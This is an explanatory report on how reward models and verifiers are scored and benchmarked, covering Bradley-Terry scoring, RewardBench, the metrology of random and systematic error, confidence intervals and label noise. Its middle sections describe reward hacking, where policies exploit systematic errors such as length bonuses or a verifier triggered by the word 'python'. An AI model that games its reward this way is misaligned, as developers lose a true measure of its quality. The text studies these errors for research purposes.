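# Random and systematic error in measuring reward model quality

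## Reward models and how their quality is measured

A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt, and developers use the score to train the language model. The prompt is the text the language model has to answer, such as a question, an instruction or the conversation so far. Researchers call the language model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is a whole response.

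Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and in textbook cases the environment supplies it. For example, a thermostat that learns by trial and error can earn a point for every step at which the room is near the target temperature. The environment supplies no such reward for a clear explanation or a tactful refusal. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward model as a learned function that replaces the environment's reward. The true reward is the score that the designer intends a response to get. Usually nobody can observe it, and the designer has to decide what it should depend on. A correct final answer that rests on faulty reasoning gets full marks if the designer cares only about answers, but rewarding it is an error if the designer cares about the reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*.

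### From preference pairs to scores

The training data for a reward model usually consist of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label that marks one response as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). The label may come from a person, another language model, or a check of the answer against a known solution. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose training method became the standard, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model.

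A label gives an order and no score. The bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden strength $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

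A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The model therefore implies some disagreement, because a judge will often pick the weaker of two responses that are close.

Developers build the reward model from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a single number instead of a next word. They then train the whole network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the formula above, with the chosen response as $y_1$, summed over all pairs. A pair adds little to this loss when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and a lot when it scores far below.

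The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result, and a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. The constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A 4 on a cooking question therefore need not mean the same as a 4 on a tax question.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

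Policy-gradient training does change it. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the low-scoring ones less so, over and over. PPO and GRPO are two common algorithms of this type. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

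The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s responses. The second is the KL penalty. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same, and it grows as the trained policy gives more probability to responses that the starting policy would rarely have produced. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the starting policy already has abilities worth keeping, and because the reward model only approximates what they want.

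KL is also a rough measure of optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a procedure selects or trains responses for a high score. For best-of-n, KL is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) needed 60,000 samples to reach 10. It also found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so comparing KL values is misleading unless they come from the same method.

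### Verifiers

For some tasks developers can do without a model of preferences. If a maths problem has a known answer, a program can compare the response with it. A verifier is a reward function with a yes-or-no output, which training treats as a reward of 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi group verifiers by what they compare a response with:

- answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it matches a reference;
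- execution-based checkers run the response, as when a test suite runs a program;
- model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response against a reference.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, instead make their main distinction between rewards from learned models and rewards from fixed rules. A language model that answers "correct" or "incorrect" is a verifier, but under this distinction it counts as a learned model.

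A verifier's yes-or-no output can't show that a wrong answer is nearly right. It also produces many ties, which is a problem for GRPO because it compares each response with the others to the same prompt. If every response in a group passes, or every one fails, the policy learns nothing from that group. A verifier can also err by accepting a wrong response (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" where the answer key has "1/2". One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite tested four configurations of widely used maths verifiers on rewrites of the reference answer, all mathematically identical to it. The most lenient configuration accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest accepted 53.8%.

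*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the real verifier with a hypothetical one that is right about every response. Nobody can build such a verifier for helpfulness or good style, but researchers can build one for arithmetic. This makes arithmetic tasks convenient for experiments, because the experimenter knows the true reward and can introduce errors on purpose.

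### Accuracy

The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of preference pairs that it ranks as the labels do. For N pairs, with $y^c$ as the chosen and $y^r$ as the rejected response,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r(x_i, y_i^{c}) > r(x_i, y_i^{r})\,\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Take five invented pairs:

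| Pair | Score of chosen response | Score of rejected response | Difference | Ranked as labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | yes |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | yes |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | no |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | +1.2 | yes |

The reward model agrees with the label on four of the five pairs, so its accuracy is 80%. Pair 2 counts as much as pair 3, even though the reward model barely separates the two responses in pair 2. If the difference in pair 4 were −3 instead of −0.2, the accuracy would still be 80%, but the pair's Bradley-Terry loss would rise from 0.8 to 3.0. Accuracy also doesn't show why the reward model and the label disagree on pair 4.

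Razin and colleagues formally define accuracy as how often the reward model orders two responses the same way the true reward does. In practice, people don't have the true reward, so they compute accuracy from labels and have to assume that the labels agree with the true reward.

### What a benchmark contains

A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, responses and labels on which anyone can compute the accuracy of any reward model. The most widely used early benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), has one chosen and one rejected response for each prompt. It contains 2,985 prompts, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). The successor to *RewardBench*, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and most of the responses come from a pool of 20 language models.

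| Domain | Prompts | What sets the chosen response apart | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question at hand, not a slightly different one | The method of generation: the rejected responses answer altered prompts |
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models, and only where both agree |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that it should decline | Rubrics, with a check by hand |
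| Math | 183 | Its answer is right | A majority vote, with a check by hand |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A checking program, with a check by hand |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers, all of which should outscore every wrong one | The benchmark's makers |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, and the reward model gets the point only if it gives the chosen response the highest score. Random guessing therefore earns 25%, compared with 50% on pairs. The final score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts nearly five times as much as one Focus prompt. The best model in Malik and colleagues' table averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% in Focus and 66.3% in precise instruction following.

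Researchers still use the benchmark in 2026, sometimes only in part. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out Ties and uses the remaining 1,763 cases. The score's usefulness to someone about to train a policy is less clear, and Malik and colleagues themselves call high accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training.

### A stand-in for the true reward

A benchmark can show whether a reward model agrees with labels on a fixed set of responses, but not what happens to the true reward while a policy trains, because the policy keeps producing new responses that would also need to be judged. Gao and colleagues needed more human judgements for this than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the "gold" reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking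 the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold score at every stage.

The gold model is usually much larger than the models under study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the size difference imitates this gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, on which it trains reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Because a gold model supplies the labels, the experimenters can control the noise in them, which they could not do with human annotators. In one version of the experiment, the response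 with the higher gold score always wins. In the other, they draw each label at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the lower-scoring response often wins when the scores are close.

The drawback is that "error" in these experiments means disagreement with the gold model. If the gold model scores long answers higher than people do, a small reward model that learns the same bias will appear to have no error.

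### Two measurements, each with its own errors

A reward model measures the quality of responses, and a benchmark measures the quality of the reward model. Either measurement can have random error, which is unrelated to anything in the prompt or response, or systematic error, which varies with some property such as length, format or topic.

| | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| **In the reward model's scores** | Scatter: two equally good responses score 1.2 and 0.7, and no property of either accounts for the gap | A bonus for length: of two equally good responses, the longer one scores higher |
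| **In the benchmark's labels** | An annotator clicks the wrong button and swaps chosen and rejected | Annotators favour long answers and mark the longer response as chosen even where it is worse |

"Scatter" here means that a reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, in no pattern that a policy could learn to exploit. It does not mean variation between repeated scorings of the same text, since a reward model normally returns the same number each time. A length bonus is a pattern that a policy can exploit by writing longer responses. Verifiers also fit in the upper row. Their error is random if they occasionally flip a verdict, and systematic if they reject every answer in decimal form.

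An accuracy figure mixes random and systematic errors in the reward model with random and systematic errors in the labels. In the five-pair example, the reward model disagreed with the label on pair 4, so its measured accuracy was four out of five. Random error in its scores may have reversed the order of the two responses, or the rejected response may have been longer and received a higher score for its length. Or the reward model may have been right and the label wrong, through a slip or the annotator's preference for longer answers, in which case the true accuracy is five out of five. Errors can also raise measured accuracy. If a reward model favours long answers and the labels do too, they will agree on pairs where both are wrong, and the model's accuracy will come out higher than that of a reward model without the length bias.

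## What makes an error random or systematic

The terms "random" and "systematic" come from metrology, the science of measurement, where they describe how error behaves when someone measures the same thing repeatedly. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the field's reference dictionary, published by a joint committee of international standards bodies (JCGM), defines systematic error as the part of the error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" over repeated measurements. Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and the two add up to the whole error.

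Suppose someone weighs a 100-gram block four times and reads 103, 105, 101 and 103 grams. The average is 103, so the systematic error is about +3 grams and the random errors are 0, +2, −2 and 0. The +3 is only an estimate, because JCGM measures random error from the average of infinitely many readings.

The usual name for the systematic part is bias. If a reading is the true value plus a bias $b$ plus a random error $e$ that averages zero, its mean squared error is

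$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b+e)^2\big] = b^2 + 2b\,\mathbb{E}[e] + \mathbb{E}[e^2] = b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e)$$

The middle term vanishes because $e$ averages zero. In the example, the squared errors are 9, 25, 1 and 9. Their average is 11, which is the squared bias (9) plus the variance (2).

A second scale with a bias of 1 gram and a variance of 10 also has a mean squared error of 11, so the two scales are equally good for a single reading. Averaging 100 readings divides the variance by 100 but doesn't change the bias, so the mean squared error falls to 9.02 for the first scale and 1.1 for the second. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error* likewise explains that repeating the measurement doesn't reduce systematic error in people's reports of what they eat. Systematic error can be corrected if someone knows the size of the bias, which here requires weighing a block of known weight.

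A verifier's verdicts and an annotator's choices are categories, so they cannot be averaged. In chemistry, IUPAC defines *systematic examination error* for such results as the fraction of wrong results that stays constant or changes predictably from one set of examinations to the next. In IUPAC's example, the right answer is B. One set of 29 examinations gives 8 B, 9 C, 8 D and 4 E, and another gives 16 B, 9 C and 4 E. The C and E results are systematic because they recur in the same numbers, whereas the D results appear only in the first set.

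### Errors that depend on the response

Egashira and colleagues define the terms for verifiers without mentioning repetition. Their random error is independent of the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, given the true reward $r^*$. For a verifier $V$ this means

$$P(V=1 \mid x, y, r^*) = P(V=1 \mid r^*)$$

Errors are random if reading an answer doesn't help predict the verdict once someone knows whether the answer is right. Experimenters usually produce random errors by flipping each verdict with a fixed probability, so the rates of false positives and false negatives stay the same throughout training, whatever the policy writes.

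A systematic error depends on the prompt and response. A verifier might accept wrong answers that are close to the right one, so its error rates can change as the policy's responses change. A systematic error doesn't have to occur every time. Egashira and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted a response containing the trigger only 80% or 50% of the time. These errors are still systematic because the trigger changes the probability of acceptance.

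The metrologists' definition and this one can classify the same error differently. For example, a verifier might accept a random 20% of wrong answers and never reject a right one. Its rewards would be too high on average, which a metrologist would call a bias. Egashira and colleagues would call the error random, since nothing about a wrong answer affects its chance of being accepted. Their definition is more useful for training because it depends on whether the policy could do anything to cause the error.

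Both ideas are needed to describe errors in numerical scores. Here are four invented responses that all deserve the same score:

| Response | Length | Bullet list? | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | long | yes | +2.8 |
| B | long | no | +2.2 |
| C | short | yes | +1.8 |
| D | short | no | +1.2 |

The average error is +2.0. Long responses average +2.5 and short ones +1.5, and within each length the scores differ from their average by 0.3. With $e$ now standing for the whole error and $z$ for length, the bias-variance identity splits once more:

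$$\mathbb{E}[e^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[e])^2}_{\text{offset: } 4.00} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[e \mid z]\big)}_{\text{pattern: } 0.25} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(e \mid z)\big]}_{\text{scatter: } 0.09}$$

The total is 4.34, and over nine tenths of it is an offset that all four responses share, which doesn't affect their ranking. The length pattern is much smaller, but the policy can exploit it.

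Bullet lists account for all of the 0.09 scatter, because the two responses above the average for their length, A and C, are the ones that have them. If we consider only length, the scatter looks random. A text from Iowa State University notes that, in measurement generally, the boundary between random and systematic error depends largely on what we know.

Taken literally, the definition of random error excludes all of a reward model's error, because the model's score for a given text is fixed and the error is therefore a function of the text. A workable definition is that an error is systematic if it depends on a property that recurs across responses, such as length or tone. This report counts an error as random if a change as small as moving one comma alters it unpredictably, because a policy that got a lucky score from such an error would learn nothing that helps with its next response.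 There is an exception if training repeats one prompt very often, since the policy could then memorise a lucky response word for word.

### What varies depends on what is repeated

NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, from the US standards institute, warns that a random component can become systematic, and the reverse, when someone uses the measured quantity differently. Medical laboratories have this problem daily. An analyser may read slightly high on Tuesday and slightly low on Wednesday. Tuesday's error is the same for every sample that day, but over a year the daily errors look like scatter. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss (2025), in *Distinguishing Constant and Variable Bias in Systematic Error*, give the relation

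$$s_{\text{long}}^2 = s_{\text{day}}^2 + s_{\text{bias}}^2$$

where $s_{\text{day}}$ is the spread of readings under constant conditions, $s_{\text{bias}}$ is the spread of the bias over time, and $s_{\text{long}}$ is the spread over a long period. If the first two are 3 and 4 units, the long-run spread is 5.

Some metrologists conclude that a varying bias becomes random error over time. Vandra and Drégelyi-Kiss disagree and regard the change as subjective, since the bias is still there on any given day. They are clearly right for a patient tested on Tuesday, because a second reading that afternoon would have the same bias. But a laboratory manager who wants to know how far results vary over a year has reason to include the daily biases in the spread. The disagreement matters less if people who call an error random also say which measurements they are repeating.

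With a reward model there are several things to repeat:

| What someone repeats | What varies |
|---|---|
| Scoring the same response with the same reward model | Nothing |
| Labelling the same pairs | Slips, and choices between responses of similar quality |
| Training the reward model with another seed | Preferences peculiar to one training run |
| Sampling new responses from the policy | Which responses happen to score too high or too low |

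A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Suppose a developer trains three reward models on the same labels with different seeds, then measures how much each one overpays for two properties:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a bullet list | +0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bonus for length | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

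The list bonus is random across seeds, and averaging the three models' scores removes it. The length bonus remains after averaging, probably because it comes from the labels that all three models share. But a developer normally trains a policy against one reward model. If that is the model from seed 1, every bullet list gets an extra 0.6 throughout training, so for that policy the list bonus is as systematic as the length bonus. An annotator's random mistake can likewise become a fixed bias in the reward model trained on it.

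### A constant added to every score

A scale that always reads 3 grams too high is the textbook case of systematic error. The equivalent in a reward model is mostly harmless, because training and best-of-n compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model adds an amount $c(x)$ to every response to prompt $x$. The average score that training tries to raise becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) + c(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + c(x)$$

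The extra term is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change.

Random verifier errors add a constant of this kind. Gupta and Joshi write the average reward as $\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$, where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the false positive and false negative rates. With rates of 20% and 10%, a wrong answer gets an average reward of 0.2 and a right answer gets 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the 0.2 that every answer gets. The gap between right and wrong answers is still 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

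An offset does cause trouble when a developer compares scores with a fixed threshold, for instance to discard every response below zero.

An experiment on noisy labels seems at first to show that reward models tolerate systematic shifts. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used labels that record how much better one response is, on seven levels from −3 to +3. Their reward model learns cut-off points along with its scores, and the cut-offs turn a difference between two scores into one of the levels. They corrupted a growing share of the training labels in two ways, either moving a label by one level or replacing it with a level drawn at random. The accuracy on *RewardBench* was:

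| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The one-level moves that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic shift noise" are random by both definitions, because each label moves up or down with equal probability, whatever the responses contain. The exception is a small inward pull at the ends of the scale, where a +3 can only stay or become +2. Afsharrad and colleagues also credit the learned cut-offs with absorbing systematic biases. The noise never reverses a preference, since a label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, and most of the information about which response is better survives.

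The error would be systematic if every annotator exaggerated by one level. The cut-offs could plausibly compensate for that too, but the experiment doesn't test it. Small differences in the table don't mean much, since accuracy was higher when every label was moved than when three quarters were.

Replacing labels at random is also milder than flipping them. A level drawn at random reverses a real preference three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels reverses only about 21% of the preferences, whereas flipping half would leave no information.

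### Verdicts flipped for a whole question

Suppose an experimenter picks 10% of the questions at random and flips the verdict on every response to them. If questions are counted as the units, the error is random across questions and constant within each one. It is random because no property distinguishes the chosen questions and another draw would pick different ones, even though each error depends on the prompt, which would make it systematic under a strict reading.

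The choice of unit affects training. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping the verdicts on up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run's. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Part of the reason may be how GRPO compares responses. If all eight responses to a hard question are wrong and the verifier flips every verdict, the rewards tie and the policy learns nothing. If it flips only one, that response's reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, and training strongly reinforces the wrong response. But when a group contains both right and wrong responses, flipping every verdict is worse than flipping one, because it pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction.

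Real verifiers also tend to fail on whole questions, but not on randomly chosen ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between failures on eight responses to the same question. A value of 0 would mean that failures are no more alike within a question than between questions, and a value of 1 would mean that a verifier fails on either all eight responses or none. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the correlation. If a verifier fails because the answer key contains an unusual fraction, the error is systematic because its cause is in the prompt.

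### Annotators who want different things

Afsharrad and colleagues list disagreement between annotators as a source of annotation error. Some disagreement does come from errors, such as misclicks. But if 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, and each chooses consistently, they disagree without anyone making a mistake.

A reward model trained on the annotators' pooled labels can't represent their consistent disagreement. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60:40 split into a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 in favour of the short answer. It gives the same difference for a population of identical judges who each choose the short answer 60% of the time. Telling the two cases apart requires the same people to judge the same pairs again. The consistent annotators would repeat all of their choices, while the identical judges would repeat 52% of them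 (0.6² + 0.4²). A dataset with one label per pair therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

Whether the disagreement counts as error at all depends on the true reward, and so on what the designer wants:

- If the designer wants to serve the average annotator, the mixture of opinions is the target. The only error comes from which annotators happened to label which pairs, and it is random.
- If the designer wants each user to get the answer that user prefers, the reward model is wrong about length for 40% of users, every time. The error is systematic and depends on who is asking.
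- If the designer has a written standard that favours detail, most annotators are systematically wrong.

The labels are identical in all three cases. Both definitions of error start from a true value, so nobody can sort the disagreement into random and systematic error until the designer makes this choice.

### Errors the policy cannot trigger

In ordinary training the policy chooses its response but not the prompt, so it cannot exploit an error that depends only on the prompt's topic, even though that error is systematic. If a reward model adds one point to every response about cooking, the point cancels like any other offset. If a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the policy gets no useful signal there, and Egashira and colleagues point out that training on that domain can at best plateau.

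The policy regains some control if the error depends on both the topic and the response. For example, if a reward model overvalues cautious wording in medical answers, the policy can't control whether it gets a medical question, but it can answer one cautiously.

The direction of an error also matters, but differently for scores and verdicts. Only differences between scores count, so a one-point penalty on short responses is the same error as a one-point bonus on long ones. For verdicts, false positives and false negatives have different effects. If a verifier accepts any response that contains a certain word, the policy can get the reward just by including that word. If the verifier rejects correct answers written in English, the policy can learn to avoid the false negative by switching to Chinese, but it still has to solve the problem to get the reward.

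### Three classes of error

For the effect on training, the important division within systematic error is whether the policy can profit from it. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. The same test works for numerical scores, which gives three classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Given the true reward, the error depends on no property of the prompt or response | A verifier flips one verdict in ten by lottery |
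| Systematic but not exploitable | The error depends on such a property, but the policy can't produce the trigger often enough, or gains nothing by it | A verifier rejects every answer in one domain |
| Exploitable | The error favours the response, and the policy can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it | A reward model gives a bonus for length |

Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Egashira and colleagues gave several policies a verifier that accepted any response containing the word "python". This verifier ruined the training of two base models, which had no instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model never wrote the word during training, so the verifier's false positive rate for that model was zero.

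Verifier errors also vary in how easily a policy can exploit them. In another experiment, the verifier accepted every response whose length fell within a set interval. Most intervals were hard for policies to hit, and the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3. It rose higher when the interval was wide or lay near 300, the average length that responses reach in training with a correct verifier.

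## Random error in a benchmark score

A reward model's measured accuracy would differ slightly if the benchmark contained other items or if other annotators had labelled them. If a language model is the judge, the measured accuracy can also change between runs.

Whether the choice of items counts as a source of error depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, US guidance from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own items (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy across the wider population of similar items (generalized accuracy). A reward model that ranks 850 of 1,000 pairs as labelled has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 85%, because it returns the same scores every time. But developers want to know how it will do on other prompts, and for that purpose the 1,000 pairs are only a sample.

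### Too few items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a large, unseen population. The standard error of an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent items is then

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{1000}} \approx 0.0113$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, or ±2.2 points here. If someone drew many sets of 1,000 pairs and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population accuracy.

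Adding items narrows the interval, but halving it takes four times as many. PPE Preference, which has 16,000 human-labelled pairs according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), would give ±0.6 points at the same accuracy. Scores on subsets of a benchmark are much less precise. For example, the best model's score of 66.3% in precise instruction following on *RewardBench 2* is based on 160 prompts and has an interval of ±7.3 points. That domain alone contributes about ±1.2 points of uncertainty to the six-domain average.

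The formula is unreliable on very small sets. JudgeBench, a benchmark for language models that act as judges, has only 37 coding items in the version that *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined. For a judge that gets 36 of them right, the formula gives an interval from 92.1% to 102.5%. The Wilson interval, which doesn't assume a symmetric bell curve around the measured accuracy, runs from 86.2% to 99.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against using the bell-curve approximation for sets smaller than a few hundred items.

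### Comparing two reward models

Suppose reward model A scores 85% and reward model B scores 87% on the same 1,000 pairs, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of the pairs:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 81% | 4% | 85% |
| **A wrong** | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| **Total** | 87% | 13% | 100% |

If we ignore that both models saw the same pairs, the variances of the two accuracies add up:

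$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15 + 0.87 \times 0.13}{1000}} \approx 3.0 \text{ points}$$

A paired comparison takes the difference on each item instead. B's result minus A's is +1 on 6% of the pairs, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest. The average difference is 0.02 and its variance is $0.10 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$, so the interval is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0996}{1000}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points}$$

Pairing removes the variation that comes from some items being hard for both models. An unpaired comparison would need about 2,400 items to be as precise. The 2-point lead is still borderline. B won 60 of the 100 pairs on which exactly one model was right, and 100 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 5.7% of the time.

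Pairing requires the results for every item, but many leaderboards publish only averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across many benchmarks and pairs of language models, the paired variance was usually close to the variance of a single model's results, so the single-model variance can serve as a rough estimate. A reader who knows only that A scored 85% could therefore put ±2.2 points on the gap, close to the true ±2.0 here.

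Miller also gives a formula for planning a benchmark. For a reward model, whose scores don't vary between runs, it reduces to

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of the difference}}{\text{gap}^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. A gap of 2 points with the variance above takes about 1,950 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the chance is only about one half.

Smaller gaps quickly become too small to detect with the test pairs available. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of about 170,000 labelled pairs of chatbot responses. Randomly swapping 10% of the training labels lowered the resulting reward model's accuracy by 0.9 points and reversed its preference on 11% of pairs. From those two figures, the formula gives about 10,700 test pairs needed to detect the drop, more than the 8,552 in HH-RLHF's test set.

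### Related items counted as independent

The calculations so far assume that each item adds new information. But RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models notice small errors regardless of writing style, repeats each prompt with several combinations of styles. One of its prompts, "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", appears in nine versions. A reward model that mistakes the question for a threat will probably fail on most of them.

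Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. In an equivalent form, it adds up the deviations from the overall accuracy $a$ within each group $g$ before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{k \in g}(r_k - a)\Big)^{2}}$$

Here $r_k$ is 1 if the reward model gets item $k$ right and 0 if not. If the model tends to get all the items in a group right or all of them wrong, their deviations add up instead of cancelling. With groups of equal size $m$ and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. With nine versions per group and a correlation of 0.5, the ±2.2 points become ±4.9.

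Miller found factors of this size in real language model benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, the factor was only 1.10.

An alternative is to draw random samples of whole groups from the benchmark and measure how much accuracy varies across the samples. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. Both corrections use existing results, but they only make the interval reflect the actual uncertainty. To narrow it, benchmark builders need new prompts, since more versions of the old ones add little. The small-sample problem also returns when there are few groups, and *Don't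 Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that it affects clustered standard errors too.

### Labels flipped at random

A mislabelled pair does more than widen the interval, because it also moves the accuracy. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $e$, whatever the responses contain. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the label in two cases. Either both are right, which has probability $a(1-e)$, or both are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)e$. The observed accuracy is therefore

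$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Every accuracy moves towards 50%, and the gap between two reward models shrinks by the factor $1-2e$. With 15% of labels wrong:

| True accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 78.0% |
| 85% | 74.5% |

The models stay in the same order, but the gap between the last two shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. The interval on the gap doesn't shrink with it. When two reward models rank a pair differently, exactly one of them agrees with the label, whichever way the label points, so flipping labels doesn't change the share of such pairs. The 2-point gap between A and B would appear as 1.4 points with the same ±2.0 interval, and detecting it would take about 4,000 pairs instead of 1,950.

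Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* have four responses, so a wrong label is less likely to match a reward model's wrong choice. If wrong labels are spread evenly over the other three responses, the factor is $1-\tfrac{4}{3}e$, or 0.8 for the same error rate.

Anyone who knows $e$ can solve the formula for $a$, but the answer depends heavily on the assumed error rate. An observed accuracy of 78% corresponds to a true accuracy of 85% if 10% of the labels are wrong, 90% if 15% are, and 97% if 20% are.

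The formula also assumes that the model's errors are independent of errors in the labels. Land and Bikel found that this assumption fails badly for one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B. It agreed with 78% of the labels that they flagged as probably wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. On a benchmark with 10% of such labels, this difference would add about 4 points to its measured accuracy. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them, but they couldn't check without access to the training data.

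### How many labels are wrong

HH-RLHF has had the most scrutiny. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better, without regard to the original labels. GPT-4 chose the "rejected" response at least three times out of four on 20,938 of the 76,256 training pairs (27.5%). Another 548 pairs had two identical responses.

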